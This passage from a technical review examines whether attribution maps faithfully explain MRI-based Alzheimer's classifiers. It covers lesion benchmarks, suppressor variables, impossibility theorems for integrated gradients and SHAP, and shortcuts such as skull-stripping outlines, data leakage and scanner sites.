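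The most important result for a doctor is that precision ranged from very good to very poor across individual slices, even though the network had classified all of them correctly. A good average is therefore weak evidence that any one map is precise.

A faithful map can still have low precision. All the lesions in a slice have the same type of shape, so a network could get the answer from just one of them. If a slice contained four lesions of equal size and the map highlighted the only one the network used, its precision could be as low as 0.25. A network may also ignore the interior of a lesion, which the answer key includes, because round and irregular lesions differ in their outlines.

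### How far the lesions resemble Alzheimer's disease

The lesions only roughly imitate white matter hyperintensities, small areas of damage that become more common with age and in some forms of dementia. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between round and elongated lesions has no physiological basis. They chose it because, if one of the classes were healthy brains, there would be no obvious correct explanation for that class.

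Small bright patches resemble the shrinkage of Alzheimer's disease even less. Shrinkage is gradual, spreads over connected regions and occurs in roughly the same places in most patients. It moves the boundaries of existing structures without adding new objects. Oliveira and colleagues also used an all-zero image as the reference for integrated gradients and similar methods. This reference suits light lesions better than dark shrinkage, so their results may overstate how well these methods would work on Alzheimer's scans.

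The correct voxels for shrinkage would be hard to define. If a hippocampus has lost a fifth of its volume, they could be the remaining tissue, the fluid that replaced the lost tissue, or the boundary between them. The benchmark is still useful for rejecting methods, because one that can't locate a distinct lesion is unlikely to do better with a diffuse change. But success with lesions is no evidence that a method can locate shrinkage.

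### Suppressor variables

The background of a scan can improve a classifier's accuracy without containing any sign of the disease. Suppose a classifier takes in two measurements, the size of the ventricles (*x*₁) and the size of the head (*x*₂). Ventricles are larger in people with the disease, but also in people with large heads. If *s* is the disease signal and *d* is head size relative to the average, then

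*x*₁ = *s* + *d* and *x*₂ = *d*.

The classifier *x*₁ − *x*₂ recovers *s* exactly. Head size alone carries no information about the disease, but subtracting it removes the nuisance *d* from ventricle size. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. If *s* and *d* are independent and *d* has three times the standard deviation of *s*, ventricle size alone accounts for only 10% of the variation in *s*, while the two measurements together account for all of it.

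A patient with *s* = 1 and *d* = 3 has measurements of 4 and 3 and a score of 1. Gradient times input assigns 4 to the ventricles and −3 to head size, as do integrated gradients, SHAP and occlusion with zero as the reference. A healthy person with the same head size has *s* = 0 and a score of zero, but still gets attributions of 3 and −3. If the software displays absolute values, half of the colour on the healthy person's map belongs to head size and half to ventricles that are normal for that head size.

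Layer-wise relevance propagation with β = 0, which ignores negative evidence, avoids the problem only for some patients. It gives this patient's ventricles the whole score. But for a patient with an unusually small head, with *s* = 1 and *d* = −3, the measurements are −2 and −3, and head size receives the whole score because it makes the only positive contribution.

A well-chosen reference does help. If the reference is a healthy person with the same head size, integrated gradients gives the first patient attributions of 1 and 0. But this only works for nuisances that the researcher knows about and can match. For example, a network that takes in a whole scan might use healthy tissue to estimate how bright the scanner makes the image, and nobody would think to match people on that.

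### Whether attribution to a suppressor is a mistake

Stefan Haufe, Rick Wilming and their colleagues, who also worked on the lesion benchmark, call attributions like the −3 false positives. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023), they propose that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. Their medical example is a blood marker or similar measurement whose normal level differs between men and women. A classifier that corrects for sex will diagnose the disease more accurately, but a clinician who sees sex highlighted may wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in one sex. They point out that readers usually take a highlighted brain region to be a correlate or even a cause of the disease. On simple artificial images, most of the methods they tested, including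 LRP, SHAP and LIME, couldn't distinguish suppressors from informative pixels.

The reply is that the attribution is faithful to the model and is wrong only if someone reads it as a statement about the patient. The classifier's score does depend on head size. If the software recorded the first patient's head size as 0 instead of 3, the score would rise from 1 to 4. A deletion test would correctly show this dependence. A developer would also want to know that an error in measuring head size could cause a false diagnosis, which a map that left head size blank would hide.

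Three members of the group treat the same fact as an objection to faithfulness tests in *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023). They cite a proof that faithfulness, when itself used as an attribution method, can give suppressors arbitrarily high importance. They therefore doubt that these tests can replace comparison with a known answer.

The statistical criterion also has a problem, because it can miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose a diagnosis depended on whether two measurements were both above average or both below it. Each measurement alone could be unrelated to the diagnosis, although the two together determine it, so both would count as unimportant under a criterion that considers one feature at a time. *cc-Shapley* (2026) accepts that suppressors cause trouble for many methods, but it similarly notes that interactions can create information that no single variable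 contains.

The two sides agree on the arithmetic but disagree about a map's purpose. If the map is meant to show what the classifier relied on, the reply is right and head size should appear on it. But Haufe and colleagues are right about the danger in a clinic, where a neurologist looking at a coloured brain will probably think of the disease before thinking of noise correction.

### Shapes on noisy backgrounds

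*XAI-TRIS* tests how often methods highlight uninformative pixels when the task is harder. Its images are 64 × 64 pixels and contain T-shaped or L-shaped blocks on a background of noise or photographs. In the simplest task, each class has its own shape, which appears in a fixed position. In another, the shapes vary in position and rotation. In a third, every image contains both shapes. In one class they are both bright or both dark, and in the other one is bright and one is dark. Each shape is bright in half the images of either class, so no single pixel is associated with the class. Clark and colleagues still count the shapes as important because they built the classes from them, which is sensible but goes beyond the statistical criterion.

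To create suppressors, the researchers smoothed the noise so that neighbouring pixels had similar values. A pixel under a shape then contains the shape plus some noise, and a pixel just outside it contains nearly the same noise alone. Subtracting the second pixel from the first is the calculation *x*₁ − *x*₂ again.

Clark and colleagues compared sixteen attribution methods on three kinds of model. The maps were usually less accurate on smoothed noise than on independent noise. No method was best overall, and models that classified about equally well could have very different maps. On smoothed backgrounds, the Laplace edge filter beat nearly all the attribution methods in the task with moving shapes and in the task with bright and dark pairs. Clark and colleagues admit that the strong contrast between the moving shapes and the background makes that task less realistic and probably helped the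 edge filter. Still, attribution methods ought to do better than an edge filter, because they have access to the network and the filter doesn't.

A follow-up on photographs suggests why it often doesn't. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs and added a translucent watermark to some pictures. In one version, the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped predict the class. In a second, it appeared on half of each, and in a third, the network never saw it during training. They measured how much attribution fell on the watermarked area, relative to the average for the whole image.

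When the test image contained a watermark, the watermark's area received about twice the average attribution in all three versions. The watermark's presence explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in this measure, depending on the method, while whether it had been informative or uninformative during training explained only 2% to 3%. Yet the networks clearly differed. The one trained with the informative watermark had an AUC of 0.92 on images like those in its training set, but only 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the class.

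Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect how much a feature stands out in the image. High attribution to a watermark isn't necessarily unfaithful, because a watermark can disturb a network that has never seen one. The AUC of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test pictures had them. The results of a second experiment are harder to explain this way. When Clark and colleagues reversed the coding of brightness, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, the networks were as accurate as before, but Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP gave the watermark less attribution than the same area without it. For these methods, how the image was stored had more influence on attribution than what the network had learned.

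The study used photographs, and its watermarks were much easier to see than brain shrinkage would be. But the dependence on how brightness is coded could easily carry over to MRI, where fluid is dark on one type of scan and bright on another.

### Correcting the maps for suppressors

A map meant to show which features carry information about the disease has to use the training data as well as the model. For a linear classifier, Haufe and colleagues had already proposed replacing each weight with the covariance between the feature and the classifier's output. In the example with head size, the output equals *s*. The ventricles keep their attribution because they vary with *s*, and head size loses its attribution because its covariance with *s* is zero.

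Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extended this to neural networks with a method called PatternLocal. It first fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one image, as LIME does. It then calculates

*aᵢ* = Cov(*xᵢ*, *ỹ*) / (Var(*ỹ*) + λ),

where *ỹ* is the output of the linear model, *xᵢ* is feature *i*, and λ is a constant that stabilises the result. The covariance and variance come from the training images, with more weight on those that resemble the image in question.

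On the *XAI-TRIS* images, PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other attribution methods in the two harder tasks, although edge filters matched or beat it for moving shapes on smoothed noise. Gjølbye and colleagues also tested PatternLocal on a smaller version of the artificial-lesion data. The table gives two measures, and lower is better for both. One is the distance the attribution would have to move to match the lesions, as a fraction of the greatest distance between two pixels. The other is the share of attribution outside the lesions. The last two columns count only values above 0.9, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

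| Method | Distance, whole map | Outside lesions, whole map | Distance, top values | Outside lesions, top values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |
| DeepLIFT | 0.103 | 90% | 0.171 | 57% |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.102 | 90% | 0.158 | 55% |
| Plain gradient | 0.124 | 93% | 0.171 | 80% |
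| Guided backpropagation | 0.124 | 93% | 0.167 | 80% |
| Laplace edge filter | 0.131 | 96% | 0.185 | 100% |
| Sobel edge filter | 0.137 | 95% | 0.276 | 100% |

Over the whole map, PatternLocal did worse than both edge filters and every other method except LIME. It had the shortest distance only when the comparison was limited to the highest values. Even then, integrated gradients put a much larger share of its attribution inside the lesions, although this share varied greatly from slice to slice. Gjølbye and colleagues conclude that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both datasets, but these figures don't support that. They argue that comparing the top values is more realistic because people mostly look at the brightest regions. That is reasonable, but it makes the result depend on a threshold.

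PatternLocal and LIME were at a disadvantage because they worked with patches of similar pixels, which couldn't follow the outline of a lesion exactly. But several methods, including PatternLocal, also had an advantage they couldn't have with real patients, because Gjølbye and colleagues tuned their settings by comparing maps with the true lesions in a separate set of images. The network was more than 90% accurate at telling the lesions apart, but when whole maps were measured, even the best method put 89% of its attribution outside the lesions.

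The correction also makes the map less faithful, because it removes head size even though the score depends on it. It can also credit a feature that the classifier ignores if that feature varies together with one the classifier uses, as can the version of SHAP that fills in expected values. Finally, it requires representative training data, which a hospital that buys a finished classifier may not have.

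Haufe co-wrote all of these benchmark studies and the PatternLocal paper, so the evidence comes from a fairly small group of researchers who define importance the same way.

### A theorem about integrated gradients and SHAP

Benchmarks can show that a method fails on particular data. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general limit for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the scan's score and the reference's. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both conditions.

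The theorem concerns questions about how the score would change if a feature changed by up to some amount δ. A doctor might ask whether slightly more shrinkage would raise the score, for example. It makes two assumptions:

1. The feature can take a continuous range of values around the patient's own, and the reference lies at least partly outside the range in question.
2. The type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

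Now suppose someone uses the attribution to decide between two possible behaviours of the model, such as "rising" and "flat". Sensitivity is the guaranteed rate of detecting the first behaviour in any model that has it, and specificity the guaranteed rate of recognising the second. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

If a test detects the first behaviour 90% of the time, its guaranteed rate of recognising the second is therefore at most 10%. Random guessing can achieve the same two rates.

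Three small models show why. Each takes in one feature *x*, with a reference of 0 and a patient at *x* = 1:

- *f*(*x*) = *x* is rising at the patient's value.
- *f*(*x*) = min(1, 2*x*) is flat there.
- *f*(*x*) = min(4*x*, 3 − 2*x*) is falling there.

All three have a score of 0 at the reference and 1 at the patient's value. By completeness, the attribution must be 1 in every case, so it can't show whether a small increase in the feature would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged. That effect depends only on how the model behaves near the patient's value, while the attribution depends on its behavior all the way from the reference to that value.

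The theorem concerns guarantees, so it doesn't prove that every integrated gradients map of an Alzheimer's classifier is useless. Training might produce networks that behave more simply than the worst cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real networks, ten for each of eight standard datasets. They checked whether the attributions could predict which way a feature would move the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but were no better than chance on images. The image tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, whereas people usually read a brain map by region. The theorem, however, also extends to groups of features.

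*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the result unsurprising, because a simple sum can't be expected to describe a highly complex model. This criticism is a little unfair, since none of the three models above bends more than once. *Sum-of-Parts* also gives its own impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and a positive result for methods that assign scores to groups of features. The positive result is more encouraging for maps based on brain regions.

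### Questions that can still be answered

Bilodeau and colleagues show that narrower questions can be answered reliably. If the model is linear, most attribution methods describe its behaviour correctly. For a sufficiently small change in the input, the plain gradient gives the right answer for any differentiable model, though SHAP and integrated gradients may not. The three small models have gradients of 1, 0 and −2 at *x* = 1, so the gradient distinguishes them. But it can't predict the effect of a change large enough to matter clinically.

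For larger changes, the dependable approach is to change the feature and run the model again. Suppose the score can't change faster than *L* per unit of the feature, and the question is whether it moves by at least ε when the feature changes by up to δ. After *n* runs with randomly chosen changes, a simple test never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))*ⁿ*.

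With *L* = 1, a change of up to 0.05 in the feature and an effect of 0.01, five runs are enough for 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change independently. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for ten pixels, so testing every combination of voxels in a hippocampus is infeasible.

A researcher can avoid most of this work by asking about one realistic change at a time. "Would this patient's score fall if the hippocampus were 10% larger?" involves a single quantity and could be answered with a few dozen edited scans. Dyrba and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind, though with cruder editing, when they moved simulated shrinkage across one person's brain.

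## Shortcuts in Alzheimer's classifiers and whether maps expose them

Real collections of brain scans, unlike artificial test images, contain unintended cues, such as traces of the software that processed a scan or the hospital that took it. A classifier that learns such a shortcut can do well in testing and then fail on patients from elsewhere. Developers increasingly use attribution maps to look for shortcuts before that happens.

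### The outline left by skull-stripping

Skull-stripping, the step that removes everything outside the brain, is one suspected source of shortcuts. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) trained the same small CNN on eight versions of the same scans. They took 990 ADNI scans of 159 Alzheimer's patients and 990 of 201 cognitively normal people, matched the groups by age and sex, and kept all of a person's scans in the same set. They warped every scan to a standard template.

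Four of the versions kept the skull, and software removed it from the other four using a separate mask for each person. In each group, one version kept its grey levels. In the other three, voxels above a brightness threshold became white and the rest became black. The thresholds were 13.75%, 27.5% and 41.25% of the typical brightness of white matter.

Tinauer and colleagues trained the network 30 times on each version, using ten random splits of the data and three sets of starting weights. The average accuracies on the test scans were:

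| Version of the scans | With skull | Skull-stripped |
|---|---|---|
| Grey levels | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, lowest threshold | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, highest threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

Skull-stripping raised accuracy on the ordinary scans by more than ten percentage points. Black-and-white scans have no contrast between grey and white matter, but at the highest threshold the network was as accurate on stripped black-and-white scans as on scans with all their grey levels. At the lowest threshold, a stripped scan is little more than a silhouette of the brain, and the network still reached 78.1% accuracy. Maps computed with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) showed relevance concentrated at the brain's outline. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the network relied on contours introduced by skull-stripping.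 They compare the network to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from people.

The maps alone would be weak evidence for this, because a map that only traced edges would also highlight the outline. The accuracy on silhouettes is more convincing, but each version of the scans had its own network. A new network that works without texture doesn't prove that the original didn't use it. Remove and retrain, discussed earlier, has the same weakness.

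Tinauer and colleagues tried to close this gap by comparing the maps. The maps for ordinary stripped scans correlated at 0.51 to 0.58 with those for black-and-white stripped scans, but at only 0.08 to 0.23 with those for scans that kept the skull. This difference arises partly because LRP gives no relevance to zero-valued voxels, so the maps for stripped scans can't highlight anything outside the brain. The most relevant areas also overlapped little. Even among the stripped versions, the area two maps shared was only 15% to 17% of the area covered by either.

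### Whether the outline is a shortcut

Alzheimer's disease changes the outline of the brain as the tissue shrinks. Warping the scans to a template removes only part of this change, as Tinauer and colleagues acknowledge. A network that uses the outline may therefore be crudely measuring brain loss, which is a real but nonspecific sign of the disease. Using the outline is a shortcut only to the extent that the network relies on features added by the masking software, and the experiment can't separate these from real shrinkage.

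In an earlier study, Wen and colleagues also compared scans with and without skull-stripping, and balanced accuracy was 0.86 with it and 0.85 without. They had drawn one mask on the template and used it for everyone, so its edge was identical in every scan. This fits the idea that individual masks gave the network of Tinauer and colleagues its extra ten points. However, Wen and colleagues used a much larger network, and Tinauer and colleagues had tuned theirs to the stripped scans. Training one network on the same scans with both kinds of mask would be a fairer test.

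In the table, black-and-white scans that kept the skull gave 78.0% accuracy at the highest threshold, which the skull-stripping explanation doesn't easily account for. That threshold probably turns much of the fluid around the brain black, so the brain's outline would be visible even without a mask.

Tinauer and colleagues used the exact McNemar test, which compares two networks on the scans that only one of them classified correctly. After correction for multiple testing, 120 of 600 comparisons with the ordinary stripped scans were significant. Only 20 of these involved the black-and-white stripped scans or the 78.0% version. The researchers take this as little evidence of a difference, but the tests don't prove that the versions are equally good.

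But each test set had only about 300 scans, from roughly 54 people, and no accuracy difference smaller than about ten percentage points was statistically significant. The tests could easily have missed a real loss of three or four points. The averages over 30 runs are more informative. They show practically no loss at the highest threshold and a loss of 3.5 points at the lowest.

The best evidence for a shortcut comes from a test on Austrian scans in Tinauer and colleagues' supplement. Accuracy on ordinary stripped scans fell from 81.6% to 72.9%, while accuracy on scans with the skull held steady at 72.3%, so the advantage from skull-stripping almost disappeared in a new population. The number of brain voxels also differed systematically between the Austrian and ADNI scans after skull-stripping, but not before it. The outline left by stripping can't be the whole explanation, though, because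 at the two lower thresholds accuracy fell to about 52% even on black-and-white scans that kept the skull.

### Sorting maps into groups

Checking hundreds of maps one by one is slow, and an average can hide a strategy that the classifier uses for only some people. Spectral clustering sorts the maps into groups first. Software calculates the similarity *W*ᵢⱼ between every two maps and forms the matrix

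*L* = *I* − *D*^(−1/2) *W* *D*^(−1/2),

where *I* is the identity matrix and *D* is a diagonal matrix holding each map's total similarity to the others. If the maps form *k* groups with almost nothing in common, *L* has *k* eigenvalues close to zero, followed by a jump. The largest jump therefore suggests how many groups there are. Researchers then average the maps in each group and inspect the results.

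Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers*, applied this to R2* scans, a type of MRI that is sensitive to iron, using 226 scans of patients and 226 of normal participants. In people with Alzheimer's disease, iron often builds up in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. A network trained on whole scans was 64.2% accurate, and one trained on skull-stripped scans was 77.0% accurate. A third, trained on whole scans with an extra training signal for keeping relevance inside the brain, was 75.9% accurate.

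The last two networks were about equally accurate, but their maps formed different groups. After the researchers warped the maps to a template, only the third network's groups matched the diagnoses. One group came entirely from patients and had more relevance in the right basal ganglia. Another came mostly from normal participants and had equal relevance on both sides. For the network trained on stripped scans, groups in the unwarped maps seemed to reflect the brain mask and brain volume. These groups merged after warping, so a team that looked only at warped maps would have missed them.

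The study is good evidence that classifiers with similar accuracy can work differently. It is weaker evidence that the third network had learned to detect iron, because its training directly rewarded maps with relevance inside the brain. Clustering also can't isolate a shortcut that the classifier uses the same way for every scan, since all the maps would show it.

A person still has to interpret each group of maps. In the skull-stripping study, Tinauer and colleagues found a group with relevance in the skull and called it an unexpected strategy for classifying Alzheimer's. They could recognise it as unexpected because the skull is obviously the wrong place to look for the disease.

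### Sex and race as shortcuts

A person's sex or race is much harder to see in a brain scan. Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, first tested whether networks could recognise them. They measured performance with the F1 score,

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*),

where *TP* is the number of people correctly assigned to a group, *FP* the number wrongly assigned to it, and *FN* the number missed. A perfect score is 1. On skull-stripped ADNI scans, two networks scored between 0.87 and 0.93 for sex. For race, they scored 0.98 for White participants and 0.77 to 0.81 for Black participants, of whom only 17 were in the test set.

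A network that can recognise sex won't necessarily use it for diagnosis. To test whether classifiers do, Achara and colleagues built training sets in which diagnosis and sex were correlated, for example with most patients male and most normal participants female, and reversed the pattern in the test set. The classifiers did clearly worse than ones trained and tested on data with matching proportions, especially at recognising Alzheimer's. The effect was smaller for race, but there were too few Black participants to create an equally strong imbalance. These results show that classifiers can learn demographic shortcuts when demographics and diagnosis are correlated in the training data, but not how often ordinary Alzheimer's classifiers do.

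Achara and colleagues then computed Grad-CAM maps. At first they had difficulty finding common patterns that would prove the biased classifiers were using sex or race. They turned to a statistical comparison instead, ranking the brain regions by attribution in each map and averaging the ranks for each network. From these averages they calculated two differences for every region:

*B* = *r*(biased classifier) − *r*(baseline classifier)

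*P* = *r*(network trained to recognise sex or race) − *r*(baseline classifier)

If the bias moves attribution towards regions that reveal a person's sex, *B* and *P* should be correlated. For ResNet50, a CNN, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.59 in the two sex experiments and 0.32 in the race experiment. For a transformer network, the corresponding correlations were 0.66, 0.67 and 0.08.

Some of this correlation is automatic, because both differences subtract the same baseline ranks. If the three sets of ranks were unrelated and equally spread out, *B* and *P* would still correlate at about 0.5. Achara and colleagues ran a permutation test to allow for this, and three of the six results remained significant, including, oddly, the 0.08. The 0.85 is the most convincing, but even that result required a second classifier trained on balanced data and a third network trained to recognise sex. A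 developer would build these only after suspecting that sex was the shortcut.

### Recognising the person instead of the disease

Data leakage creates another shortcut. If scans of one person are in both the training and test sets, the network can recognise the brain by its individual shape and repeat the label from training. That label will usually be right for a patient's later scans, because Alzheimer's disease is irreversible. *Deep Learning in Alzheimer's disease* (2019), a review, warns that the shape of the individual brain then influences the decision more than signs of dementia do.

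Wen and colleagues describe four ways in which leakage happens:

1. Researchers divide the data by scan or slice, so the same person ends up in more than one set.
2. They split the data too late, after creating altered copies of the images or selecting features.
3. They start from a network that has already seen some of the test participants in another task.
4. They choose the network's settings using the test set.

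To measure the effect, Wen and colleagues deliberately put slices from the same people in both the training and validation sets. Balanced accuracy was 1.00 on the validation set but only 0.75 on people the network had never seen. With a correct split, the same type of network scored 0.79 in validation and 0.76 on new people, so leakage had inflated the validation score. Wen and colleagues also found that two teams that reused the public code of a study reporting 99% accuracy each reached only 82%.

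Very high accuracies are common on datasets of single slices that researchers have enlarged with artificial images. *ADD-Net+* examines one popular set of 6,400 MRI slices. The developers of an earlier network, ADD-Net, had doubled it to 12,800 images before splitting it, and reported 98.63% accuracy. Their method creates an artificial image by blending a real one, *x*, with a similar one, *x*′:

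*x*(new) = *x* + λ(*x*′ − *x*), with λ between 0 and 1.

If *x* is in the training set and the blend is in the test set, the network has already been trained on part of the test image. *ADD-Net+* avoids this by splitting the data before creating any blends, and reports 89.69% accuracy. But the dataset has no patient identifiers, so slices from one person may still be in both the training and test sets. The paper's description of its method as "leakage-free" therefore applies only to the artificial images.

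Leakage also may not explain ADD-Net's high accuracy. When *ADD-Net+* repeated the original order of steps, accuracy was 64.01%, although the ADD-Net paper didn't fully specify its settings. Until someone tests such a network on people whose scans weren't in its training data, a reader can't tell how much of its accuracy comes from signs of dementia.

Readers should therefore check how a study split its data before they interpret its maps. The shapes of the hippocampus and ventricles differ between individuals, so a network can use them to recognise people as well as disease. A faithful map would highlight the hippocampus in either case. *ADD-Net+* presents Grad-CAM maps that change with the stage of disease, but these can't show whether its network recognises the disease or the person.

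### Whether maps reveal leakage

In *Development of an Interpretable Deep Learning System for the Identification of Patients*, Atnafu and Diciotti (2024) used leakage to create the biased models whose maps were discussed earlier. They trained the same CNN design twice on slices from 100 patients and 100 healthy people. Accuracy was 71.62% when all of a person's slices were kept in one set and 95.12% when slices were divided regardless of person.

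The reported sign of bias is the size of the values in the maps, not their location. Gradients reached 0.8 without leakage and 0.000008 with it. The range of SHAP values shrank from ±0.0075 to ±4 × 10⁻¹². Grad-CAM values changed little.

A very confident classifier would produce tiny gradients even without leakage. If *p* is the probability of Alzheimer's, its gradient is

∂*p*/∂*x*ᵢ = *p*(1 − *p*) · ∂(*S*(AD) − *S*(normal))/∂*x*ᵢ.

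The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 when the classifier is undecided and about 0.00001 when it is 99.999% certain. Leakage often makes a classifier certain, but an easy task can too. This sign of leakage also disappears if software rescales each map to its own maximum, as it often does. The drop from 95% to 72% when the data are split correctly is much clearer evidence of leakage than anything in the maps.

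### Scanners and hospitals

Scanners from different manufacturers produce slightly different images, and hospitals use different settings. If one hospital contributes mostly patients and another mostly healthy people, a classifier can partly predict the diagnosis by recognising where the scan came from. Something similar happened with a network trained to detect hip fractures, which relied on the type of scanner, according to a 2019 study cited in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022).

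ADNI offers the same opportunity. Tinauer and colleagues list the origins of the 3,269 scans from which they selected 1,980. Four sites contributed only patients and seven only normal participants. One site had 83 scans of patients and 24 of normal participants, while another had 11 and 122. A rule that guessed the diagnosis of these scans from the site alone would have a balanced accuracy of about 70%, close to the 71.1% that the network achieved on scans with the skull. The 70% figure overstates how well the rule would do on new people, because the rule is fitted to the same scans and many people were scanned repeatedly. Tinauer and colleagues matched the groups by age and sex, but not by site.

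The proportion of patients varied less between manufacturers. Patients accounted for about 38% of the scans from GE machines, 34% from Philips and 28% from Siemens. Tinauer and colleagues also cite research in which scanner effects persisted after attempts to correct for them.

A drop in accuracy on another dataset is hard to trace to the scanner. In one experiment by Wen and colleagues, a network trained on ADNI had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on new ADNI participants and 0.86 on an Australian dataset with similar scanning and entry criteria, but only 0.68 on OASIS. OASIS differed in both its scanning protocols and its rules for diagnosing Alzheimer's, and either could have caused the drop. Testing on ADNI sites left out of training would be a better check, because the diagnostic rules would stay the same.

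### Looking for a shortcut that nobody suspects

The skull, a hospital label and a bright artefact all have a place in the image, and a person who knows about them can look for them on a map. A developer usually doesn't know what the shortcut is. Adebayo and colleagues studied this situation with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added one of three cues to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network had learned the cue, they measured how often adding it changed the prediction:

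spurious score = P(network predicts class *j* with the cue, given that it didn't without the cue),

where *j* is the class that had the cue in training. They counted a network as relying on the cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores for all the cues were below 0.1.

They then compared maps using a measure of visual similarity, on which 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. These are the results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays:

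| Maps compared | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network relying on the tag, image with tag, against an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network, image with tag, against the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Both networks, image without tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

When the image contained the tag, maps of the network that relied on it highlighted the tag fairly well. However, maps of the normal network often highlighted it too. Similarly, in experiments by Clark and colleagues, maps highlighted watermarks whether or not they had been informative. Someone looking for the tag could therefore see it on the map and wrongly conclude that a normal network relied on it. Guided backpropagation gave the best result for the network that relied on the tag, but the most misleading one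 for the normal network.

The last row represents a developer who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the problem in this case. For guided backpropagation, the two networks' maps were very similar. For the other methods they differed considerably, but maps from two normal networks might differ just as much, since retraining alone can change a map. A developer with a single network also has no normal network to compare it with. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

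Cardozo, Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that existing ways of evaluating explanations have serious weaknesses and that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown shortcuts after all. Their criticism is fair insofar as a single similarity score is hard to interpret. But a measurable difference between maps is useful in practice only if a person can tell from it that something is wrong.

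Adebayo and colleagues tested whether maps expose shortcuts in a study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For classifiers that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, and it was still 3 when participants had been warned about possible shortcuts. The maps made people somewhat more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the faulty classifiers.

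Only one group rejected them, with a median rating of 2. These participants had received the warning and used TCAV, a method that tests whether a prediction depends on a concept the user names in advance. The results may not transfer directly to radiologists, who know much more about their images than most people know about dog breeds. But radiologists know about anatomy and disease, and many shortcuts involve neither.

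Maps can therefore expose a shortcut if it is visible in a specific part of the image and someone is looking for it. Adebayo and colleagues advise developers to compute the maps on images that contain the suspected cue, and for the class linked to that cue. Maps computed on other images or for other classes may not reveal the shortcut.

### Cues spread over the whole scan

Some shortcuts have no particular location. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 2, with 1 coming from the hippocampus and 1 from the average brightness of the brain, which depends on the scanner. At a resolution of 1 mm, one hippocampus has about 3,000 voxels and the whole brain about 1.2 million. A complete attribution method would give each hippocampal voxel about 1/3,000, which is 400 times the 1/1,200,000 it would give each voxel elsewhere. If software coloured only the highest values, the map would show only the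 hippocampus, even though half the score came from brightness.

Adding up the attribution by region wouldn't necessarily help. The half that came from brightness would be divided among dozens of regions, so none would stand out. Contrast, noise and sharpness cause the same problem, because they are properties of the whole image.

If the patients in a dataset are older than the healthy participants, a classifier can improve its accuracy by estimating age. This shortcut is hard to detect from a map because ageing, like Alzheimer's disease, shrinks the hippocampus and enlarges the ventricles, so even a faithful map would highlight the regions a neurologist expects to see. Matching the groups by age before training, as Tinauer and colleagues did, removes most of this shortcut.

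Developers can use the spurious score of Adebayo and colleagues to test for reliance on any cue they can name, without a map. They could also alter the contrast of every scan, or scan the same volunteers on two machines, and count how many diagnoses change. Maps would be most useful for suggesting shortcuts that nobody had thought of, but they did worst at this in the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues.

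## Alternatives to explaining a black-box classifier afterwards

Even a faithful attribution map shows only where a classifier found its evidence, and it takes several tests to establish that a map is faithful. Some researchers would rather build models that people can understand directly. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that medicine and criminal justice should use such models for high-stakes decisions. Rudin calls a model interpretable if its designers have restricted its form so that people can follow it, for example by using only a few meaningful measurements.

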